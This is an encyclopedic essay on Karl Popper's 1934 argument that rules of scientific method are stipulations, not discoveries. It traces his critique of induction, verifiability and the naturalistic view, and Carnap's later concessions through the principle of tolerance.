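# Popper's critique of methodological naturalism and how conventions of method become dogmas

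## Rules of scientific method and why their status is disputed

Methodology, in the philosophy of science, is the theory of the rules by which people test scientific statements and keep or drop them. One such rule is that experimenters should be able to repeat a result before anyone relies on it. Philosophers disagree about which rules are right and about what a rule of method is, for example whether it is a fact about how scientists behave or a decision somebody has taken. In 1934 the Viennese philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that rules of method are conventions (*Festsetzungen*, or stipulations), meaning rules or definitions that people adopt by decision and can argue about, but that are neither true nor false. He thought that philosophers who believed they had found the rules by observing science had laid down conventions without noticing it. A convention that nobody notices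 easily becomes a dogma, a rule that its holders have placed beyond criticism.

Popper made the argument in his first published book, *Logik der Forschung* ("logic of research"), which appeared in Vienna in 1934 with 1935 on the title page. His own English version, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, followed in 1959. In 1934 he was thirty-two and held no university post, though he had a doctorate and was qualified to teach mathematics and physics in secondary schools.

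Much of the book is an argument with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick that included Rudolf Carnap, Otto Neurath and Herbert Feigl. They admired the exact sciences and regarded traditional metaphysics as meaningless. Popper called them and their allies, such as Hans Reichenbach in Berlin, positivists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he shared their interest in scientific method and their distrust of older ways of doing philosophy. The Circle never invited him to join, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* attributes to his sharp manner and his hostility towards Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Tractatus* had inspired the Circle's attack on metaphysics. Neurath nicknamed him "the official opposition", a title Popper enjoyed.

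### Induction and its regress

Induction is inference from particular cases to a general statement, such as from reports of individual white swans to "all swans are white". Many of Popper's contemporaries took it to be the method that sets empirical science apart. Popper rejected this view in the book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, arguing that the general statement does not follow from the reports, because the next swan may be black however many white ones people have seen.

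A defender of induction can try to justify the step from observed cases to all cases by adding a premise, a principle of induction, such as "What has held in many varied cases, without exception, holds in all." Together with the reports of white swans, this premise logically implies that all swans are white. But the premise is not a truth of logic, since a person can deny it without contradiction; a world in which old regularities break off is easy to describe. If people know it at all, they must know it from experience, presumably because generalisations of this sort have mostly turned out well. Inferring that the principle holds from a finite list of past successes is itself an induction, however, so it needs a second principle, about principles, which needs a third, and so on without end. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had seen the root of this difficulty in the eighteenth century,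 and Popper credited him with it.

Popper was unconvinced by attempts to defend the principle of induction. Reichenbach had written that the whole of science accepts the principle, that nobody seriously doubts it in everyday life, and that without it scientists could no longer tell their theories from a poet's inventions. Popper replied that the whole of science might be wrong. Immanuel Kant had tried to establish the principle as something we know before any experience, and Popper judged that the attempt had failed. The most common fallback is to say that observed cases make a general statement probable, though not certain. The same problem remains, because somebody must still defend a principle that takes us from the observed cases to that degree of probability.

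The regress shows that nobody can justify induction from experience without already assuming induction. Popper also concluded that scientists can do without induction, but this does not follow from the regress, and most commentators have rejected it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its article on the wider philosophy Popper built on these ideas, gives the example of Bertrand Russell, who knew that induction was logically weak but still held to it, and thought Popper's alternative a philosophy of despair.

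### Verifiability, falsifiability and demarcation

If induction does not distinguish empirical science from everything else, including mathematics, logic and metaphysics, the question remains what does, if anything. Popper called this the problem of demarcation.

The Vienna Circle's main distinction was between sense and nonsense. Under the verifiability criterion of meaning, a statement that is not a matter of pure logic has meaning only if experience could show it to be true. Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Circle, wrote that the meaning of a statement "is the method of its verification". By this criterion, a sentence about a swan on a certain pond has meaning because one can go and look, but a thesis about the ultimate nature of causation does not.

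Applied strictly, the verifiability criterion rules out the laws of physics along with metaphysics. A universal statement such as "All swans are white" covers every swan there has ever been or will be, so no number of observations could show it to be true. Schlick accepted this consequence. Crediting Wittgenstein, he held that a law of nature is not a genuine statement but a prescription for forming statements. Popper took this as a refutation of the criterion, since the search for such laws is the main task of physics. Critics have added that no experience could verify the criterion itself. This objection applies only if the criterion is presented as a discovery, not if it is openly proposed as a definition, and Popper's case against the naturalistic view depends on this difference.

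Popper built his replacement on a point of elementary logic. Write S for "is a swan" and W for "is white". The general statement is then

∀x (Sx → Wx), which is equivalent to ¬∃x (Sx ∧ ¬Wx),

or in words: there is no swan that is not white. A report of one white swan, Sa ∧ Wa, does not entail this, and neither do a million such reports. A single report of a swan that is not white, Sb ∧ ¬Wb, contradicts it outright. For richer theories the inference has the form that logicians call *modus tollens*: if the theory, together with a description of the starting conditions, entails a prediction, and the prediction is false, then the theory and the description cannot both be true. So observation reports can contradict a universal law but can never prove it. With purely existential statements the situation is reversed. One black swan proves that there are black swans, while no amount of fruitless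 searching refutes the statement that there are unicorns somewhere.

Popper therefore counts a theory as part of empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out at least one possible basic statement, a report of an observable event at a particular place and time. The law of the conservation of energy rules out the report that a perpetual motion machine is running at a given place. "It will rain here tomorrow" is an empirical statement, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because it rules out nothing. On this view, a theory that rules out more also gives us more information about the world.

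People often confuse a falsifiable theory with a falsified one. A theory is falsifiable if some possible report would logically contradict it, so a true theory can be falsifiable too. Popper liked the example of general relativity. Einstein's theory and Newton's predicted different amounts of bending in starlight passing near the Sun, so at least one of them had to fail when Arthur Eddington measured it during the eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory passed, and it remained as falsifiable as before.

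Popper also insisted that he had never offered a criterion of meaning. He said falsifiability separates one kind of meaningful statement from another. He called unfalsifiable statements metaphysical, meaning only that experience could not refute them, and he thought some metaphysical ideas, such as speculative atomism, had greatly helped science.

### What kind of statement is a rule of method?

The logic described so far concerns only statements. It does not settle what people will do when a refuting report comes in. Reichenbach raised this at once, in a note on Popper's first short publication of his view in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 1933. He objected that one can protect any theory from refutation with an ad hoc manoeuvre, a change made for no other purpose. Someone who believes that all swans are white can explain away a black one without contradicting himself. He can answer that whiteness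 is part of what "swan" means, so the bird is something else. He can also say that the witness was lying, or suppose that the water contained an undetectable dye.

In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) granted all of this, writing that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". His remedy was to add rules about how to treat theories. Under the best known of these, when a prediction fails, scientists should accept an extra assumption, or auxiliary hypothesis, only if it makes the whole system more testable than before. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated with Newton's laws. They assumed that an unseen planet was pulling at it and worked out where that planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. The assumption saved Newton's laws, but it also exposed them to a new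 test that they could have failed, since there might have been no planet there. Assuming an undetectable dye adds no such test to the swan theory.

The rule "do not rescue a theory with ad hoc assumptions" is not a truth of logic, since the man with the dye breaks it and remains perfectly consistent. Popper remarked that logicians may be able to say whether a statement is testable, but that logic has no bearing on whether anyone takes the trouble to test it. Nor does the rule seem to state an observed regularity, since scientists sometimes break it. Popper noted that those who defended Newton's mechanics against Einstein often called the awkward results unreliable, or the discrepancies merely apparent. If historians found that half of all physicists had behaved like this, most of us would conclude that they had broken the rule, not that there was no such rule.

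This result was awkward for the Vienna Circle, whose members recognised only logic and empirical science. Popper recalled that for two years before his book came out, they kept telling him that a theory of method belonging to neither was impossible and that anything outside both was nonsense.

Philosophers have given three main accounts of what a rule of scientific method is. On the naturalistic view, which Popper ascribed to the positivists, a correct rule looks like an instruction but describes how scientists proceed, so methodology is an empirical science that studies scientists. Popper himself held that a rule of method is a convention, comparable to the rules of a game. The later American philosopher Larry Laudan held that it is an empirical claim about means and ends. On his account, "do not rescue theories ad hoc" means something like "if you want theories that predict well, do not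 rescue them ad hoc".

The status of a rule of method determines what could show it to be mistaken. If the rule describes how scientists behave, a good survey of laboratories could refute it. If it is a convention, no survey could refute it, and a critic would have to show that it leads to inconsistencies or defeats the purpose for which people adopted it. If it is a claim about the means to an aim, the critic should look for episodes in which scientists reached better theories by breaking it.

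Popper's answer has a difficulty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. He wanted the choice of rules to be rational, but he could not treat methodology as a science of science because he thought that it prescribes as well as describes. *The logic of scientific inquiry* starts from the French physicist Pierre Duhem's observation that scientists disagree about their methods and so do not always know what they are doing. It argues that stating openly a rule that people had followed without noticing is already a gain, and that methodology is therefore partly descriptive and partly prescriptive. This is plausible, but it does not explain how to judge the prescriptive part.

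### Four meanings of "naturalism"

The word "naturalism" has at least four uses in related discussions, but only the naturalistic view of method is at issue here. Popper called it "the naturalistic approach to the theory of method". The later label "methodological naturalism" is confusing because the phrase is much better known in another sense.

In its better-known sense, methodological naturalism is the rule that science explains things only by natural causes, whether or not anything supernatural exists. The philosopher Paul de Vries gave the phrase this meaning in 1983, and disputes over creationism made it famous. In October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6 to 3 to make pupils aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer. Parents sued, and in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*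 (2005) Judge John E. Jones of the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ruled against the board. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he found that intelligent design "is not science" because its proponents allow supernatural causes. According to *What the Dover Case Says* (2005), a post on the evolution weblog The Panda's Thumb, he called the exclusion of such causes a "ground rule" of science and defended it partly by its record of usable results. One can ask about the status of this rule too, but Popper's argument of 1934 was not about the supernatural.

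Popper also had a separate dispute about method in the social sciences. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as articles in the 1940s and as a book in 1957, he classed doctrines as "pro-naturalistic" or "anti-naturalistic" according to whether they favoured using the methods of physics in the social sciences. He criticised both. He believed that all the sciences share one method, which is to propose solutions and try to refute them. In a lecture at Tübingen in 1961 he attacked a "misguided naturalism" whose followers told sociologists to start from measurements and proceed by induction. He thought they were urging sociologists to copy a method that physicists do not use.

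The remaining use comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who proposed in 1969 that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, should become part of psychology. Of the other three uses, this one is closest to the view Popper attacked, since both treat what makes a claim to knowledge good as a question for an empirical science. Popper's book appeared thirty-five years before Quine's proposal, so it was not aimed at him, but later philosophers who hold that we can test rules of method as we test other empirical claims owe Quine a good deal.

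## Popper's argument against the naturalistic view, step by step

Popper's attack on the naturalistic view takes up section 10 of his book, which fills less than two pages in the first German edition. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, moves quickly there between reporting how his opponents reason and criticising them, and he does not number his steps. Set out in order, they are:

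1. Positivists recognise only two kinds of meaningful statement, the truths of logic and the statements of empirical science.
2. Methodology is not logic, so for a positivist it must be an empirical science, and what it studies must be how scientists behave.
3. Before anyone can study how scientists behave, somebody must settle who counts as a scientist, and that is a decision, not an observation.
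4. The result of the study therefore rests on a convention, and the people who present the result as a discovery have not noticed it.
5. The convention is therefore liable to turn into a dogma.

Popper attributed to positivists the belief that only statements of logic and empirical science have meaning, which he did not share, to explain why anybody would want a science of scientists. His own criticism begins with the question of who counts as a scientist, and it would apply equally to people who reach the naturalistic view for other reasons, as Quine later did.

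### From two kinds of statement to a science of scientists

According to Popper, the positivist wants there to be no meaningful problems outside the empirical sciences, and in particular no separate theory of knowledge or method. Popper objected that the positivist presents this wish as a fact about which statements have meaning. Anyone can fulfil the wish by defining "meaning" so narrowly that every inconvenient question counts as meaningless.

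Popper wanted to analyse what it is to learn from experience, and he proposed treating "experience" as the method by which empirical science tests its theories. He expected positivists to have no use for this inquiry, because they took experience for granted and left anything further to psychologists. Since rules of method are plainly not truths of logic, he expected positivists to conclude that methodology belongs to some empirical science, such as a science of how scientists behave at work. For "at work", the German original, *Logik der Forschung* (Popper, 1935), uses *amtieren*, a verb suited to officials carrying out their duties, and the English translation loses this small joke.

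Popper gives little evidence that positivists reasoned like this, saying only that he does not expect them to respond in any other way. He cites two books for the naturalistic approach, one by Hugo Dingler from 1921 and one by Viktor Kraft from 1925, as examples of what some people called an "inductive theory of science". Kraft belonged to the Vienna Circle, but Dingler was not a member, and Popper later treats him as a leading conventionalist, someone who regards the laws of nature as our own free creations. Positivists could also have called methodology nonsense, and members of the Circle had told Popper something close to this. The view he attacks is therefore partly his own construction, though this matters less because later philosophers did come to hold similar views.

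### Why observation cannot settle who is a scientist

Popper did not believe that the methods of an empirical science could answer disputed questions such as whether science uses a principle of induction. He said his doubts grew when he remembered that what we call a science and whom we call a scientist are always "a matter of convention or decision".

Suppose a researcher wants to avoid the decision by observing what scientists have in common. She must first choose which people to observe as scientists. She could go by university posts, publications in certain journals or what people call themselves, but these rules will produce different lists. She could ask the public whom they regard as scientists, but then she has to decide whose opinion to ask and what to do when people disagree. Studying the procedures of science instead of the people does not avoid the decision either, because someone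 must still say whose procedures are scientific.

In Popper's text this point strengthens a doubt he already has. He does not give the original reason for that doubt, but it is easy to supply one. Suppose everybody agrees on who the scientists are, and one of them measures the boiling point of a liquid twenty times. A believer in induction will say she is collecting cases that support a general statement, while Popper will say she has tried twenty times to refute it. Both descriptions fit her behaviour in the laboratory, so a record of it does not decide between them. Asking her may not help either, since people can be wrong about how they reason.

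So the naturalist has made at least one decision, and perhaps several, about whom to study and what to count as "using induction". Such decisions are legitimate, but Popper objects that the naturalist doesn't notice making them and mistakes the resulting convention for a discovery, which makes it liable to turn into a dogma. He applied this criticism to the positivists' criterion of meaning, to their idea of science, and therefore to their idea of empirical method.

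Much of Popper's argument depends on the naturalist's failure to notice that she has adopted a convention, as a footnote he added while the book was in proof shows. Carnap had just published *The Logical Syntax of Language*, in which he adopted a "principle of tolerance": philosophers should state openly which form of language they choose, and should not prohibit others. Popper wrote that, as far as he could see, his criticism no longer applied to Carnap's book. By the same reasoning, it does not apply to a naturalist who says openly whom she has chosen to study, and why.

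### What Popper concedes and what he proposes instead

Popper grants that a naturalistic methodology "has its value, no doubt", and that a student of the logic of science can learn from it. He seems to have meant this. According to the British Academy's memoir of Popper, he found the book on scientific method by Kraft, the first member of the Circle he met, valuable. But he argued that what he called methodology is a different subject.

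As an example of this other subject, Popper proposed comparing two systems of rules, one with a principle of induction and one without, instead of asking whether scientists use such a principle. He asked whether introducing the principle leads to inconsistencies, whether it helps us, and whether we need it. His German word for "helps us" is *zweckmäßig*, "suited to its purpose", which is a little more exact, because a rule can suit one purpose and not another.

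He states his verdict in a single sentence and does not work through the comparison at that point, but his earlier discussion of induction supplies most of it. Take a system with these two rules:

- Accept only statements that experience supports.
- Count a general statement as supported when many varied cases agree with it and none conflicts.

The second rule rests on a principle of induction, and any attempt to support that principle from experience starts the regress that Popper took from Hume. A regress is not strictly a contradiction, and someone who accepts this one principle without support from experience has a consistent system. Popper's charge of inconsistency therefore holds only against strict empiricists, such as the positivists he had in mind, who allow no such exception.

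The other system has no such rule. People propose general statements as guesses, derive predictions from them and drop the statements whose predictions fail. No step in this procedure goes from observed cases to a general conclusion, so the system can do without the principle, provided that its purpose is to find and remove errors. It is less clear whether the system can do without it if we also want advice on what to rely on. An engineer choosing between a formula that has passed a thousand tests and a new one that has passed none will want to know why past success is a reason to expect the old formula to hold tomorrow. Rules that only cover when to drop a theory do not seem to provide that reason. Popper himself said that the choice of rules depends on which of several possible aims we adopt, so the claim that we do not need induction should also depend on the aim.

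Popper says his verdict rests on this comparison, not on a finding that scientists never use the principle. He kept to this view for decades. Oliva (2021), in *O convencionalismo metametodológico de Popper*, quotes a passage from Popper's later *Postscript* to the book in which he denies that methodology is an empirical discipline that the history of science might test, and calls it philosophical and perhaps in part a normative proposal. Oliva also notes that in a few places Popper presents his view of method as supported by the way science has developed, which is hard to reconcile with that denial. One of the three questions, whether a rule helps us, also looks at least partly like a question of fact. This gives a basis for Laudan's view that rules are claims about means and ends.

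### An invented survey

A made-up example shows how the decision about who counts as a scientist can change a result. A researcher asks 200 physicists and 300 epidemiologists, who study how diseases spread through populations, whether they reason inductively. Eighty of the physicists and 240 of the epidemiologists say yes.

| Who counts as a scientist | Say they reason inductively | Share |
|---|---|---|
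| Physicists only | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Epidemiologists only | 240 of 300 | 80% |
| Both | 320 of 500 | 64% |

If "scientists use induction" means that most scientists say they do, the statement is false when only physicists count as scientists and true when both groups count, even though nobody's answer changes.

The size of each group matters as well. If epidemiologists make up a share *p* of the sample, the share of people saying yes is

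0.4(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.4 + 0.4p,

which passes one half when *p* is greater than one quarter. A researcher who includes epidemiologists but interviews only a few of them will still report that most scientists do not reason inductively. Nothing in the answers tells her what *p* ought to be. She could copy the proportions in the working population, but for that she would need to know who belongs to the population.

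She could sensibly publish the two figures separately and say nothing about "scientists". This removes most of the difficulty, though she still has to decide who counts as a physicist, and whether to include, say, an engineer with a physics degree. But she can no longer claim to have found out what the method of science is, which was the claim that interested Popper.

### A strong reading and a weak one

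In English, Popper's main sentence about the naturalists is sweeping. He writes that "whenever" they think they have found a fact, "they have only proposed a convention". Taken literally, this means that every finding about scientific method is only a convention.

This strong reading is wrong. Once the researcher has drawn up her list of 200 physicists, it is a fact that 80 of them said yes. If she reports 90, anybody with the questionnaires can show that she is mistaken, which would be impossible if the result were a mere convention. The strong reading would also turn the results of nearly every empirical study into conventions, because nearly all studies need definitions. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, which reduced the number of planets in the solar system from nine to eight. The definition was a decision, but it is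 still a fact that eight bodies satisfy it, and the vote did not change Pluto's mass. The strong reading also conflicts with Popper's concession, since there would be little to learn from studies whose results were all conventions.

Popper's German is more restrained on this point. In close translation, he writes that the naturalistic view is uncritical and does not notice that it makes stipulations where it supposes it has knowledge, and "so its stipulations become dogmas". This lacks the "whenever" and "only" of the English version, though it is stronger in one respect, since the English convention is only "liable to" turn into a dogma. Careless translation does not explain the difference, because Popper prepared the English version himself, with the help of Julius Freed and Lan Freed. In *Grundprobleme der Erkenntnislogik*, a German reprint of these sections, he put later additions in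 square brackets into nearby sentences but left this one unchanged. He may have seen no difference between the two versions, or he may have thought the English more forceful, but the German gives the better argument.

The argument still supports the weaker claim that we cannot determine whose behaviour we should count, or what scientists ought to do, by counting what scientists do.

The survey illustrates the part about choosing, and a case from medicine illustrates the part about what people ought to do. In the early 1840s, doctors at the general hospital in Vienna regularly went from dissecting corpses to delivering babies without disinfecting their hands. A survey of their practice would have found almost complete agreement, but that agreement would not have justified the practice. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had them wash in a solution of chlorinated lime, and deaths from childbed fever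 fell sharply. That settled the question for everyone who wanted the mothers to live. The weak reading allows this kind of argument, from what happens when people follow a rule, and excludes only arguments from how common the rule is.

On the weak reading, Popper has shown less than his tone suggests. His argument still applies to a philosopher who observes some physicists, concludes that "science" proceeds by induction, and then tells psychologists that they must do the same or stop calling their work science, but not to a careful study of scientists that states its sample and gives no advice. The philosopher chose to observe physicists and to treat them as a model, and observation did not determine either choice.

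### Stipulation and convention

The English word "convention" makes the argument harder to follow. Popper's German word is *Festsetzung*, from a verb meaning to fix or lay down, and Germans use it for setting a price or a date, which somebody has to decide. In English, a convention is often a custom that nobody decided on, such as shaking hands. If rules of method were customs in this sense, we would find them by watching what scientists customarily do, which is the naturalistic view. Readers who take "convention" to mean "custom" can therefore attribute to Popper the position he was attacking.

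The English version is not consistent, either. It translates *Festsetzungen* as "decisions" in the heading of section 9 and as "conventions" in the heading of section 11. In the remark about who is to be called a scientist, it translates a single *Festsetzung* as "convention or decision". "Stipulation" would have worked in all three places and kept Popper's position further from conventionalism, the doctrine of Henri Poincaré and Dingler that the laws of nature are themselves conventions. Popper rejected that doctrine and regarded only the rules for dealing with laws as conventions. Oliva marks this distinction by calling Popper's own view "metamethodological" conventionalism.

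Reichenbach used "convention" more narrowly still. According to Oliva, Reichenbach agreed that nobody can prove what science should aim at, and that choosing an aim is an act of will. But he called this choice a bifurcation, or fork in the road, rather than a convention, because different aims lead to different results. The choice between feet and metres for measuring a table is a convention in his sense, since either unit lets us say everything the other does. The choice between looking for true theories and looking for a pleasant way to pass the time is a fork. Popper's *Festsetzung* covers both kinds of choice. Most of the rules Popper cares about are forks, so being "conventions" in his sense does not make the choice between them unimportant or a matter of taste.

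### Definitions that fit the world better than others

One objection applies even to the weak reading. Popper writes as if people were free to call anything a science, but some definitions are better than others, and which ones are better seems to depend partly on facts about the world. Whales are fish if we define fish by their shape and where they live, but mammals if we classify animals by their bodies and ancestry. The second definition lets us predict that a whale we have never examined will have lungs and give milk. Biologists chose it because they had found that it groups together animals that are alike in many other ways. In the same way, "scientist" may pick out a real kind of person or activity, and a definition that includes astrologers and leaves out chemists may be mistaken.

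Popper's comparison of science with chess makes him more open to this objection. Chess did not exist before it had rules, so the people who made the rules could not get them wrong. Howard Sankey, a philosopher of science, points out that people practised science before Popper proposed any rules for it. A definition of science can therefore be judged against an existing practice.

The best answer on Popper's behalf is that a definition can suit one purpose better than another. Botanists count the tomato as a fruit because it develops from the flower and contains the seeds. In 1893 the US Supreme Court held that it was a vegetable under a customs tariff because people ate it with dinner and not as dessert. Both classifications follow real features of tomatoes. We can't decide from those features whether to do botany or collect duty, but once we have decided, they are a good guide to which classification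 to use. Someone who wants to know how certain professions recruit and reward their members may be right to group physicists, economists and theologians together. Someone who wants to know how people find errors in their theories about nature will need a different grouping.

Popper's remarks about definitions agree with this answer. He says that his only reason for proposing falsifiability as the mark of empirical science is that it is fruitful, and that scientists can judge the definition by whether its consequences match their idea of what they are trying to do. He also started from clear cases. In *Das Abgrenzungsproblem* (1974), he says that great scientists such as Galileo, Kepler, Newton, Einstein and Bohr embody his idea of science, but that no such list, however long, would define "science" or "scientist". Hardly anyone would accept a definition that excluded Newton. The disagreements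 are about cases like psychoanalysis or economics, and we can't use the list of great physicists to settle them unless we first decide which of the physicists' features matter.

The answer saves the weak reading but raises a problem for Popper. If we can discover that a definition serves its purpose badly, then laying down a definition is not as different from making a discovery as section 10 suggests. Facts cannot settle which purpose to choose, but once we have chosen one, choosing a definition is partly a matter of finding out what works.

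### The charge that Popper's contrast is confused

The philosopher John Preston attacks this contrast directly in *Methodology, Epistemology and Conventions: Popper's Bad Start*, published in the proceedings of the 1994 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. Philosophie.ch's bibliography *John M. Preston* lists the paper as his. He argues that Popper's conceptions of demarcation, epistemology and method are confused. According to his abstract on PhilPeople, Popper held that the positivists went wrong by trying to discover a difference in nature between empirical science and metaphysics, when they should have proposed an agreement about where to draw the line. Preston grants that rules of method are conventions, but he thinks Popper's conventionalism about methodology is misplaced.

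Chess shows how one can believe both things. The rule that bishops move diagonally is a convention, since people could have played otherwise. But it is a fact that today's players follow the rule, and a visitor who had never seen the game could discover this by watching a few tournaments. Similarly, when a naturalist reports that physicists demand repeatable results, she may be reporting a convention that physicists have adopted, and it is unfair to say that she has "only proposed" one. Popper's sentence contrasts discovering a fact with proposing a convention, and leaves out discovering which conventions people follow.

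Popper could reply that he was asking which rules scientists should adopt, not which rules they follow. Watching a chess tournament cannot tell us whether chess would be a better game if bishops moved differently. This is a fair reply, but it narrows the dispute. A naturalist who only wants to describe scientists is answering a different question from Popper's, so neither has refuted the other. Popper's disagreement is then only with a naturalist who treats a description of what scientists do as a ruling on what they should do.

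## How a convention of method becomes a dogma

Popper ends his criticism of the naturalistic view by saying "Hence the convention is liable to turn into a dogma", but he does not explain the "hence". The reason seems to be that people can question a proposed rule in ways they cannot question a reported fact. If the editor of a psychology journal says, "Let us publish only results that a second laboratory has repeated", her colleagues can ask what the rule is for, how much it would cost, and whether another rule would work better. If she says instead, "Science accepts only repeated results", they can ask only whether she is right, and anyone who still dislikes the rule seems to be disputing a fact.

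A colleague might try to show that the editor is wrong by pointing out that geologists accept many conclusions about a single volcanic eruption, which nobody can repeat. She may answer that on this point the geologists are not doing science. She can always answer like this if she has made repetition part of what she means by "science" without noticing it. Her statement is then really a definition, so no observation can refute it the way it could refute an ordinary mistake about how scientists behave. Her colleagues could have talked her out of the definition if she had proposed it openly, but because it looks like a fact, nobody discusses whether to adopt it.

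The word "liable" implies only a tendency. The editor can go back to discussing the rule as a proposal if a colleague points out what she has done. But people can also adopt a rule openly as a convention and later forget that they did, as critics say happened with the 5 per cent significance level in statistics.

Popper objected to dogmas whose holders leave no way of criticising them. He quotes with approval the mathematician Karl Menger's remark that "definitions are dogmas", which means that a definition yields no insight until somebody draws conclusions from it. Popper thought that people could criticise a definition through those conclusions. He also described the observation reports that scientists accept without further testing as harmless dogmas.

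### How the verifiability criterion escaped criticism

Popper's main example is the verifiability criterion of meaning. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes the early theory behind it as the belief that a string of words has or lacks meaning as a matter of fact, just as a plant is or is not green. Thomas Hobbes and George Berkeley had already held part of this theory, that a word has meaning only if people connect it with something they can observe. Wittgenstein added the requirement that experience be able to verify the whole sentence, and the Vienna Circle adopted it from him.

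By this criterion, metaphysical sentences are meaningless. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper pointed out that this result is trivial if "meaningless" just means "not part of empirical science", because philosophers had usually defined metaphysics as non-empirical. But most people take "meaningless" to be a condemnation, so a result guaranteed by the positivists' definition sounded like a discovery about metaphysics.

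A metaphysician might object that the criterion is too narrow and that philosophers should not adopt it. This objection is not a truth of logic, and no experience could show it to be true, so a strict supporter of the criterion can call it meaningless. Popper thought this made the criterion different from other doctrines, because its supporters could also dismiss any debate about the word "meaning" as meaningless. He mocked the result with Wittgenstein's phrase "unassailable and definitive".

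Wittgenstein accepted that this applied to his own sentences too, and on the last page of the *Tractatus* he called them nonsensical. Popper compared him with Hume, who ends his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* by recommending that we burn a kind of book that, in Popper's view, includes the *Enquiry* itself.

A case from logic shows how something that looks like a fact about meaning can turn out to be a rule. Consider the class R of all classes that are not elements of themselves. If R is an element of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is:

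R ∈ R ↔ R ∉ R.

To avoid this contradiction, Bertrand Russell sorted classes into levels and held that "a is an element of a" is meaningless, not false. According to Popper, Russell believed that he had discovered this, although he could have proposed it as a rule. But Ernst Zermelo and later logicians avoided the contradiction in other ways, using languages in which the formula is grammatical. In a system that Quine published in 1937, the class of everything is an element of itself. So the formula can be meaningless in Russell's language without being meaningless in others. To prove that a sentence is meaningless in itself, one would have to show that no consistent language could express what its author intended, and Popper knew of nobody who had suggested how to do that.

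In practice, however, the criterion was less well protected from criticism than Popper's account implies. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) listed five empiricists who had criticized it, including Reichenbach, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis and Popper, and judged them right in several respects. Schlick had published a reply to Lewis. Applied strictly, the criterion meant that these objections deserved no answer, yet its supporters answered them. Popper recalled that members of the Circle called his theory of method nonsense, which suggests that some of them did use the criterion to dismiss an objection. But by 1936, according to Carnap, only the Circle's "more conservative wing" still held the strict version.

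### What happened to the laws of physics

In a 1931 article on causality, Schlick explained that physicists could still use the laws that the strict criterion excluded by treating them as prescriptions for forming statements. The law that copper expands when heated would then be an instruction to go from "this is copper and somebody has heated it" to the statement "this has expanded". Each resulting statement is about one piece of copper, and we can check it.

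The British philosopher Frank Ramsey held a similar view, and treated "All men are mortal" as a rule of the form "If I meet a man, I shall regard him as mortal". Popper traced the idea back to Berkeley. Schlick thought that it also removed the problem of induction, because nobody has to prove an instruction true. But a person who relies on the copper rule when designing a bridge still wants to know why the rule should work next summer. The problem of induction now applies to relying on the rule instead of believing the law, and Schlick did not solve it in that form.

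Carnap (1937) gives a reason from the practice of physics for treating laws as statements. Physicists join laws to each other and to reports of particular events with words such as "if", "or" and "and". They say, for example, that if Newton's law of gravitation holds, then Kepler's laws of planetary motion do not hold exactly. An instruction cannot follow the word "if" in this way. Carnap presented this as a motive for choosing a different kind of language, not as a proof that Schlick was wrong. He was probably right to be cautious, since a supporter of Schlick's view could rewrite many such sentences as remarks about rules.

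Carnap had once tried another solution, which treated laws and predictions as records of the past and present experiences from which people infer them. On this interpretation, an astronomer who predicts an eclipse for next year is talking about observations she has already made.

Popper complained that a criterion meant to separate science from metaphysics classed both Newton's law and speculation about the Absolute as pseudo-statements. This is a little unfair to Schlick, who thought that laws were indispensable to physicists as rules. But Schlick held the criterion so firmly that he changed his account of laws to keep it. If he had treated it as a hypothesis about which sentences people understand, the laws of physics would have refuted it, since physicists understand them well enough to test and argue about them.

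### Carnap's principle of tolerance and what he conceded

By the time Popper's book appeared, Carnap had stopped treating such questions as factual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology*, he introduced his principle of tolerance in 1932, in a dispute with Neurath about how scientists should word their reports of observations. The principle's best-known statement is in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), where he wrote that it is "not our business to set up prohibitions, but to arrive at conventions".

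Carnap's example there came from mathematics. Intuitionist mathematicians accept that a number with a certain property exists only if somebody can construct one, while most mathematicians also accept indirect proofs. Carnap built one artificial language that met many of the intuitionists' demands, and a richer one for ordinary mathematics and physics. He then asked what followed from choosing either, without asking which was correct, and said that this removed the "dogmatic attitude" from such debates.

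In the footnote that exempted Carnap's book from his criticism, Popper added that he had long regarded what to call a genuine statement, and whether to exclude metaphysics, as matters of decision. He also mentioned that, according to Carnap's preface, Wittgenstein had held a similar view for years in unpublished work. Relations between Carnap and Wittgenstein were already bad. Kuusela, in *Carnap and Wittgenstein*, compares Carnap's tolerance with Wittgenstein's principle that the rules of grammar are arbitrary, and discusses Wittgenstein's 1932 accusation that Carnap had plagiarised him.

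In 1936 Carnap conceded in turn that the verifiability requirement had been too narrow, because it excluded some scientific sentences as well as metaphysical ones. He replaced verification with confirmation, which comes in degrees. On this view, even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" is never completely verified, because people could always make further tests, though after a few of them it would be strange to doubt it. He wanted to modify the requirement without abandoning it.

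His other concession was about the status of the criterion, and it came close to admitting Popper's charge in section 10. The Circle used to call the sentence "This stone is now thinking about Vienna" meaningless rather than false. By 1937 Carnap preferred a scientific language that contained the sentence and counted it as false. He did not call the earlier view wrong, but wrote that "we did not recognize the question as one of decision", so the Circle had made an assertion when it should have made a proposal. He now wanted empiricists to present even their basic principle, that all knowledge of the world depends on experience, as a proposal about the language of science.

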